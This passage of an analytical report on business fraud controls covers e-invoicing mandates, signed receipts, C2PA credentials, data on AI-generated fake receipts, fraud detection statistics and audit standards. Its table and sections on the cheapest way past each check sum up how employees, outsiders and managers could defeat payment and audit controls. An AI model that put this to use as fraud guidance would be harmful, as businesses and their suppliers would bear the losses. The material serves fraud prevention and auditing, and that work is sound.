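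The last two rows come from VAT in the Digital Age (ViDA), a package of rules that the EU adopted in March 2025. ViDA is mainly a reporting system, so the tax authority doesn't have to approve a cross-border invoice before the buyer receives it. This will protect buyers less than checking each invoice first, because the authority compares the report with other data only afterwards.

Under the Italian or Mexican system, a company can refuse any domestic invoice that didn't come through the official route. A stranger then needs the real supplier's login or signing key, not just a convincing PDF. But the tax authority doesn't vouch for the bank account, so a thief can wait for the genuine invoice to arrive and then email the buyer to ask for payment to a new account. The buyer still has to confirm that change with the supplier by phone. Foreign suppliers may also be outside the system.

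A manager who invents sales has to declare each one to the tax authority. At Italy's standard VAT rate of 22%, €500,000 of false sales creates a tax bill of €110,000, unless false purchases offset it. Each invoice also needs a customer with a valid tax number. If the manager uses a real company's number, that company can see an invoice it doesn't recognize.

### Signed receipts, PDFs and photographs

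A digital signature lets a company check a document without contacting anyone. The merchant's software calculates a short code, called a hash, from the contents of the document and signs it with a secret key. Anybody can check the signature with the matching public key. If an employee changes $46.01 to $146.01, the hash changes and the check fails, however convincing the altered document looks. The employee can't produce a valid new signature without the merchant's secret key.

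Austria has required most tills to sign their receipts since 2017, to stop shops from deleting sales. Each signature includes a value from the previous receipt, so a missing receipt breaks the chain. An employer could scan the code on a receipt to check the amount, and the receipt's unique number would expose a second claim for the same dinner. But a signed receipt doesn't show who ate the meal, so an employee can submit one that another customer left on the table.

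A signed PDF invoice carries a certificate that names the signer. The buyer has to check the name as well as the signature, because a fraudster can obtain a valid certificate for a company of their own. The software also has to check the whole document. In 2019, researchers at Ruhr University Bochum altered signed PDFs in ways that 21 of 22 desktop programs failed to detect. Developers have since fixed many of these faults, but the result of a signature check still depends on the program that performs it.

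For photographs, the nearest equivalent is content credentials, which follow the C2PA standard and attach a signed record of a file's origin and edits. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, explain that valid credentials can document how a file was made but can't verify the event or transaction it depicts. Converting the file or taking a screenshot can also remove them.

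OpenAI attaches C2PA credentials and an invisible watermark to its generated images, and Google also uses watermarks. A company that looks for these signals could catch an employee who submits a generated receipt unchanged. It would learn little from their absence, because ordinary photos often have no credentials and other image models may not add any. Credentials from a trusted camera are stronger evidence that a photo is unedited, but an employee can print a false receipt and photograph it. For payments, Wu and colleagues recommend calling back to confirm, checking signed transaction logs and requiring approval from more than one person.

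Signatures on receipts are useful to a company only if it treats unsigned receipts differently from signed ones. If it accepts an unsigned receipt whenever someone says the original is lost, a forger can avoid the signature check by making that claim.

### The cheapest way past each check

The table's comparison of the three attackers is inferred from how the checks work, because no experiment has measured these costs side by side.

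| Check | Employee with an expense claim | Outsider with an invoice | Manager with ledger access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order, delivery and invoice | Rarely applies | Imitate a bill that needs no order, or find an accomplice | Approve false documents, or post an entry that needs none |
| Call about bank details | Rarely applies | Take over the supplier's phone line or get its number changed | Change the number on file first |
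| Card or bank data | Claim private spending as business | Open an account in the supplier's name | Send real money out and back |
| External confirmation | Get the merchant to lie | A real supplier confirms its own false bill | Divert the request, fake the reply or bribe someone at the bank |
| Invoice through the tax authority | Use a genuine invoice for a private purchase | A stranger steals a login, while a real supplier needs nothing | Declare the false sale and deal with the VAT |
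| Signed document | Use somebody else's genuine receipt | A stranger steals a key, while a real supplier signs as usual | Sign with the company's own key |

These checks restrict dishonest employees the most. Changing the amount on a receipt is easy when the company looks only at the image, but when the company also checks card data, the employee needs the help of a dishonest merchant. The remaining frauds mostly misstate the purpose of an expense, and they limit the employee to things they really bought or receipts they can find.

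The stranger also has much more work to do, and a successful attack on one supplier's phone or login may not help with the next. A gang may still find the effort worthwhile for a payment of several million dollars. Most of the checks barely hinder the dishonest supplier, because it owns the account, the login and the signing key.

Managers can defeat more kinds of checks than other forgers can, because so many checks begin inside the company. They decide which suppliers are on the approved list and which address the auditor receives. But the fraud gets harder as more outsiders are involved. Parmalat's forger could intercept one letter, whereas a manager who invents sales to 18 customers may have to fake 18 sets of replies and payments.

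### A registered supplier that does no work

One fraud passes every check in the table. Suppose a department head's friend owns a small consulting firm that is registered for tax and has a bank account in its own name. The department head orders $48,000 of market research from the firm. The firm does no research but sends a signed invoice through the tax authority, and the department head confirms that the work is complete. The firm answers its phone when accounts payable calls, and the company pays. The firm then declares the income, pays the tax and gives the department head half of what is left.

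All the outside evidence is genuine. It shows who sent the invoice and who received the money, but confirming that the work took place depends on the department head.

Mexico's experience suggests that this problem is large. Its tax authority publishes a list of thousands of firms that it presumes have billed for transactions that never took place, because they lack the staff, premises or equipment to do what they charge for. These firms could issue properly sealed electronic invoices until the authority identified them.

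The firm behind the fraud pays tax, has to stay registered and leaves a trail of real names and accounts, which makes the fraud easier to prosecute once somebody becomes suspicious. The company being billed can also look for evidence that the work was done. It can compare the hours billed for cleaning with the building's entry records, or have a second employee inspect a machine that was supposedly repaired.

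Market research is harder to check. Until recently, if the company asked to see the report, a fraudster had to write one or pay for it. A language model can now produce 60 plausible pages in minutes, so the report is weak evidence that anybody did the research. A reviewer could instead phone a few of the people the research firm says it interviewed, using numbers the firm did not supply.

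## What fraud cases and audit practice show

People can use language models to fabricate research and image models to fabricate meal receipts, but it is harder to find out how often they do. Most published figures come from companies that sell expense or payment software, and these companies count different things.

### AI-made receipts on one vendor's platform

The most detailed figures come from AppZen, a company whose software checks employees' expense claims. They show what share of the fake documents the software flagged were AI-generated receipts.

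| Date | AI-made share of flagged fakes |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | 0% |
| September 2025 | About 14% |
| Mid-May 2026 | 70.8% |

PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* (2026) reports that AppZen caught 1,471 AI-generated receipts from 745 employees at 174 companies. The receipts claimed $148,143 in total, or about $101 each. TechFinitive's *Real vs fake receipts* gives the period as 14 months. The averages were about two receipts per employee and $851 in false claims per company.

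The PYMNTS headline is overstated, because 70.8% is a share of flagged documents, not of all expense fraud, which also includes private spending claimed with genuine receipts. The AI-made fakes were also for smaller amounts than the older kind made from online templates, which averaged $182. By value, AI-made receipts would be about 57% of the flagged fakes.

The share also can't show whether fraud has grown. Suppose the software flagged 24 fakes a week in March 2025, all made from templates. If it flagged 24 a week in May 2026 and 17 of them were AI-made, the share would be 70.8% with no growth in the total. If it instead flagged 24 template fakes and about 58 AI-made ones a week, the share would be almost the same, but the total would have more than tripled.

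The data leave out every fake that AppZen missed. The share would rise if the company got better at recognising AI images, even if employees behaved as before. Some fakes, such as images that still carry OpenAI's record of origin, are also much easier to catch than others.

Even so, the rise is so large that many people who fake receipts have probably switched from templates to image models. The rise is weak evidence of how many people fake receipts. In Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI*, AppZen's technology chief calls fakes "an extremely small percentage" of all receipts and attributes them to a small share of employees.

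He also describes AI-made receipts as a high-volume attack that employees deliberately keep below the limits for automatic approval. The averages don't show this, though it may be true of some employees. Plenty of honest claims are for about $100, and two receipts per person is not a high volume. In the ACFE cases, expense schemes typically cost the employer $1,900 a month, which would take about 19 receipts of $101. But ACFE members probably see the more serious frauds, and AppZen may have caught many of its 745 employees early.

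### What employees admit to

Surveys can in principle count fakes that nobody caught. Emburse's *Four in Ten U.S. Employees Have Used AI* (2026) presents an online survey of 1,000 workers in the US and 1,000 in the UK, run by Atomik Research from 5 to 8 May 2026. Emburse, which sells expense software, paid for the survey. Of the US workers, 19% said they had used AI to invent a purchase, 15% to increase the value of a real one, and 6% to replace a lost receipt for a real one. The last group made a fake document but may have claimed only what their employer owed them.

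Other surveys give very different results.

| Survey | Workers | Said they had used AI to fake a receipt |
|---|---|---|
| Emburse, US | 1,000 | 40% |
| Emburse, US and UK together | 2,000 | 34% |
| Perk, several countries | 8,000 | 8% |

The combined figure comes from Emburse's *AI-Generated Receipts Are Here. Expense Controls Need to Catch Up* (2026) and implies about 28% for the UK. The 8% comes from Perk's *1 in 5 employees regularly misrepresent expenses* (2026). Both companies sell expense software, so commercial interest doesn't explain why Perk's figure is so much lower. They may have asked different questions, such as what people had ever done or what they do regularly.

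Emburse gives a margin of error of 3 percentage points, but this covers only chance variation in who took part, not errors from people who misunderstood a question or clicked through without reading. One result suggests that some did, because 9% of respondents said they had built their own AI tools for generating fake receipts.

The surveys are also hard to reconcile with AppZen's data. Suppose the 174 companies had an average of 500 employees each. If 40% of them had faked a receipt with AI, there would be 34,800 such employees, and the 745 AppZen caught would be about 2% of them. At Perk's 8%, there would be 6,960, and AppZen would have caught about 11%. Either the software misses most of these employees, or the surveys greatly overstate their number, or both.

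### Invoices, ledger entries and court cases

The payments company Ramp reported that its AI software had flagged more than $1 million in fraudulent invoices within 90 days. That total doesn't show how many of the invoices were AI-generated, though people sometimes quote such figures as if they measured AI forgeries.

Surveys of finance staff mostly measure worry. *AI fraud fears rise as payment scams hit finance teams* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a survey of 750 US respondents published by the software company Yooz. Some 48% ranked threats such as deepfakes and impersonation among their biggest emerging concerns. The survey's main result, 70%, combines respondents who had experienced an attempted payment fraud in the past two years with those who couldn't rule one out.

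ACFE members investigated the cases in the ACFE data between January 2024 and September 2025. Fraudsters created false electronic documents in 28% of the cases and false journal entries in 9%, but the data don't separate AI-made records from others. A typical fraud had lasted 12 months before anyone detected it, so many began before image models could produce a convincing receipt.

The court cases described earlier don't provide a documented example either. In the only one that involves AI, the gang allegedly used it to imitate an executive rather than to forge an invoice.

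Court records may undercount AI forgeries. A prosecutor has to prove that an invoice was false and that the defendant meant to deceive someone, and can often do so without finding out which program produced it. Trials also come long after the fraud. Neither the lack of an example here nor the rise in fake receipts shows how common AI-made invoices are.

### How frauds come to light

The ACFE asked its members how somebody first detected each fraud. These are some of the answers.

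| First detected by | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Tip | 43% |
| Internal audit | 15% |
| Management review | 13% |
| Document examination | 5% |
| Account reconciliation | 5% |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 3% |
| External audit | 2% |

Employees provided 55% of the tips, customers 21% and suppliers 11%. A tip can expose a fraud even when AI-generated records look perfect, because people may know things that contradict the records. A warehouse worker may know that a machine never arrived, and a supplier may complain that it hasn't received a payment that the ledger shows.

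Automated monitoring was rarely the first to detect fraud, even at organisations that had it. About 49% of the organisations monitored or analysed their data proactively. If all the frauds that automated monitoring detected first were at those organisations, they made up only about 6% of the frauds there.

This probably understates what detectors contribute. If software flags a payment and an internal auditor investigates it, an ACFE member might credit internal audit. If software blocks a false invoice before the company pays, there may be no loss and no case to report. The sample also excludes undetected frauds, so it can't show which method would have found them.

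Organisations that monitored their data had a median loss of $70,000, compared with $150,000 for those that didn't, and typically detected the fraud after 9 months instead of 16. Monitoring may explain part of the difference, but organisations that monitor their data tend to have other controls as well. Among organisations with at least 100 employees, 58% monitored their data and 85% had a hotline for tips, compared with 17% and 24% of smaller ones. Surprise audits were associated with similar differences, with a median loss of $74,000 instead of $149,000 and a duration of 8 months instead of 16.

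The 2% for external audit is a poor measure of how often auditors find a manager's false revenue. Outside auditors look for misstatements large enough to matter to readers of the accounts, and the median loss in the ACFE cases was $104,000, which is trivial for a large company. But the figure suggests that a company shouldn't count on its auditors to find an employee's false receipts.

The data give a company little reason to rely on a detector alone. A small company without a hotline might gain more from giving employees and suppliers a safe way to report fraud than from buying a better detector, although the ACFE figures can't prove this. The figures also cover only fraud by insiders. A stranger who sends a false invoice has no colleagues at the company who might become suspicious, so payment checks matter more for fraud by outsiders.

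### What auditors have to do

The revised international standard, ISA 240, applies to audits of periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. For companies that use the calendar year as their financial year, it will first apply to the audit of their 2027 accounts. The UK Financial Reporting Council's *ISA (UK) 240* has the same start date.

Under the standard, auditors must treat the possibility that managers override controls as a risk in every audit, however honest the managers seem. They must also test journal entries. The IAASB sets out four steps:

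- ask people who work on the accounts about inappropriate or unusual entries
- obtain evidence that the set of entries is complete
- select entries from the end of the period
- decide whether to test entries from the rest of the period too

The second step, checking that the file of entries is complete, is essential for any detector because software can't flag an entry that a manager left out. The third, testing entries made at the end of the period, makes sense because managers often adjust the accounts when they can see whether they will miss a target. But a manager who expects to miss the target can post false sales as early as March, so auditors can't safely skip the fourth step, testing entries from the rest of the year.

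Auditors must also make some of their procedures unpredictable. This helps against a manager who has tested false entries on a private copy of the auditors' detector, since the manager can't know which other entries the auditors will read. But the standard doesn't specify how much must be unpredictable, so an auditor could probably comply by changing which warehouses to visit while still reading only the top-ranked ledger entries.

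Auditors must presume a risk of fraud in revenue, which covers the manager's invented sales. They must also find out how any whistleblower programme works, which seems sensible given how many frauds come to light through tips. They don't have to use automated tools, which the IAASB says can make journal entry testing more efficient but can't replace the auditor's scepticism.

Auditing rules don't require auditors to carry out procedures designed specifically to find forged documents, but auditors must investigate if something makes them believe that a document may not be authentic. They might ask managers about the document, confirm it directly with the third party, consult an expert or use software that checks authenticity.

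Ciferi, a small accounting blog, reports that the revision removes the old standard's statement that auditors may accept records as genuine. This change encourages more scepticism but doesn't require auditors to test every document.

The warning signs in the standard include duplicate serial numbers, unexpected logos and unusual fonts. A forger with a good image model and one genuine invoice can avoid most of these. Other signs, such as a price that seems unreasonable for the goods, are harder to remove because they depend on what the auditors know. Auditors might not investigate a false invoice further if it had an ordinary price and no visible flaw, unless they had another reason to.

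In the US, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of listed companies. Its standard AS 2401 requires auditors to test journal entries, normally focusing on the end of the period, and AS 2301 requires some unpredictability in their procedures. Under AS 1105, auditors don't have to be experts in authenticating documents, but they must do more work if conditions suggest that a document isn't genuine.

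An amendment to AS 1105, for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, adds requirements for some electronic evidence that a company receives from others and passes to its auditors, such as a PDF bank statement. The auditors must understand where the file came from and how the company handled it. They must also test either whether the company changed it or whether the company's controls would prevent such changes. These requirements apply even if the statement looks normal. The checks may miss a forgery made before the file reached the company, so confirmation directly from the bank remains better evidence.

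### What inspectors found about auditors' software

Large audit firms already use software to pick out journal entries. According to Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI’s impact on audit quality* (2025), KPMG has an AI system that scores millions of entries and flags unusual ones. It matters to an audit firm both whether such a tool works as intended and whether it improves audits.

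The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) examined how the six largest UK audit firms approve automated tools before audit teams use them. Most firms had well-established procedures, but some procedures were less mature and lacked a written policy. All six tested whether a tool worked as intended, for instance by comparing its output with the expected output.

Such a test can find programming errors, but it may not show whether the tool finds fraud. The nearest-neighbour detector would pass because it calculates every distance correctly, even though six identical entries can fool it.

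Audit teams therefore need to know what a tool can miss. Only two of the six firms explicitly recorded a tool's limits or restrictions in their approval forms. Others said they covered these in training and guidance, so their teams may still have had the information. But firms typically offered formal training only for tools they expected many teams to use.

The firms also expected each audit team to check that the data it put into a tool was complete and accurate, but some approval documents didn't state this explicitly. A team that misses this check may run a good detector on an incomplete ledger. When a team builds a tool for a single audit, the team usually approves it, so the tool doesn't go through the central process.

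Firms were still adapting their procedures to the particular risks of AI and working out how to monitor the use of their tools and the effect on audits. Accountancy Age quotes the FRC's finding that the firms did "no formal monitoring" to quantify the effect on audit quality. The tools may still help, but the firms couldn't show how much.

The review is weak evidence about AI forgeries because it excluded generative AI and examined approval procedures without testing whether any tool could detect a planted fraud. It dates from June 2025, so firms may have improved their monitoring since.

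### How convincing practitioners find the fakes

Fraud professionals disagree about whether a careful reviewer can still recognise an AI-made document. Richard Atkinson, who heads fraud and identity for the credit-data company Experian in Australia and New Zealand, says detecting AI-made payslips, bank statements and other income documents in loan applications by manual review is "nearing on impossible" (Tchetchenian, 2026). The article's headline, *Experian’s fraud chief says AI documents ‘near impossible’ to detect*, omits "manual review", which makes his claim sound broader than it was.

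Ian Pay, ICAEW's head of data analytics and technology, takes the opposite view. He says in ICAEW's *Expenses fraud* (2025) that he has yet to see an AI-generated receipt that "would genuinely fool me". He thinks such receipts tend to look too perfect, with even their creases and stains too uniform. Arun Chauhan, a fraud lawyer quoted in the same article, says the fakes can be very difficult to detect.

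Part of the disagreement may come from timing. ICAEW published Pay's comment on 13 November 2025, a week before Google released the image model Nano Banana Pro. Atkinson said in August 2026 that the quality of forged documents had risen sharply when that model came out. Pay may have been right about the receipts he had seen when he commented.

The two also deal with different documents. A forger can get more physical details wrong in a photographed receipt, such as the thermal paper, folds or poor lighting. A bank statement or payslip in a loan application may be a clean digital file, so the forger doesn't have to imitate these details.

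Personal experience is weak evidence here because people don't know which fakes fooled them, so Pay can count only the ones he recognised. Atkinson probably sees forgeries that other checks have exposed, and may remember the convincing ones best. Experian also sells fraud detection services, so it benefits if lenders distrust manual review. In the laboratory test, people identified newer fakes no better than by guessing, which supports Atkinson, but they were judging images rather than reviewing a full claim.

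Besides a receipt's appearance, Pay checks whether it has the usual dates, VAT number and store number. In the same article, the lawyer Esther Phillips suggests comparing receipts with employees' diaries and past claims. Such comparisons could expose a flawless image of a receipt from Manchester if the employee was in London that day.

Pay argues that a company is in real trouble only if it habitually approves claims with little scrutiny. Automatic approval can create this habit even in a company with careful reviewers. If software pays every claim below $150 without further checks, it will pay a fake $101 receipt that no reviewer has examined.
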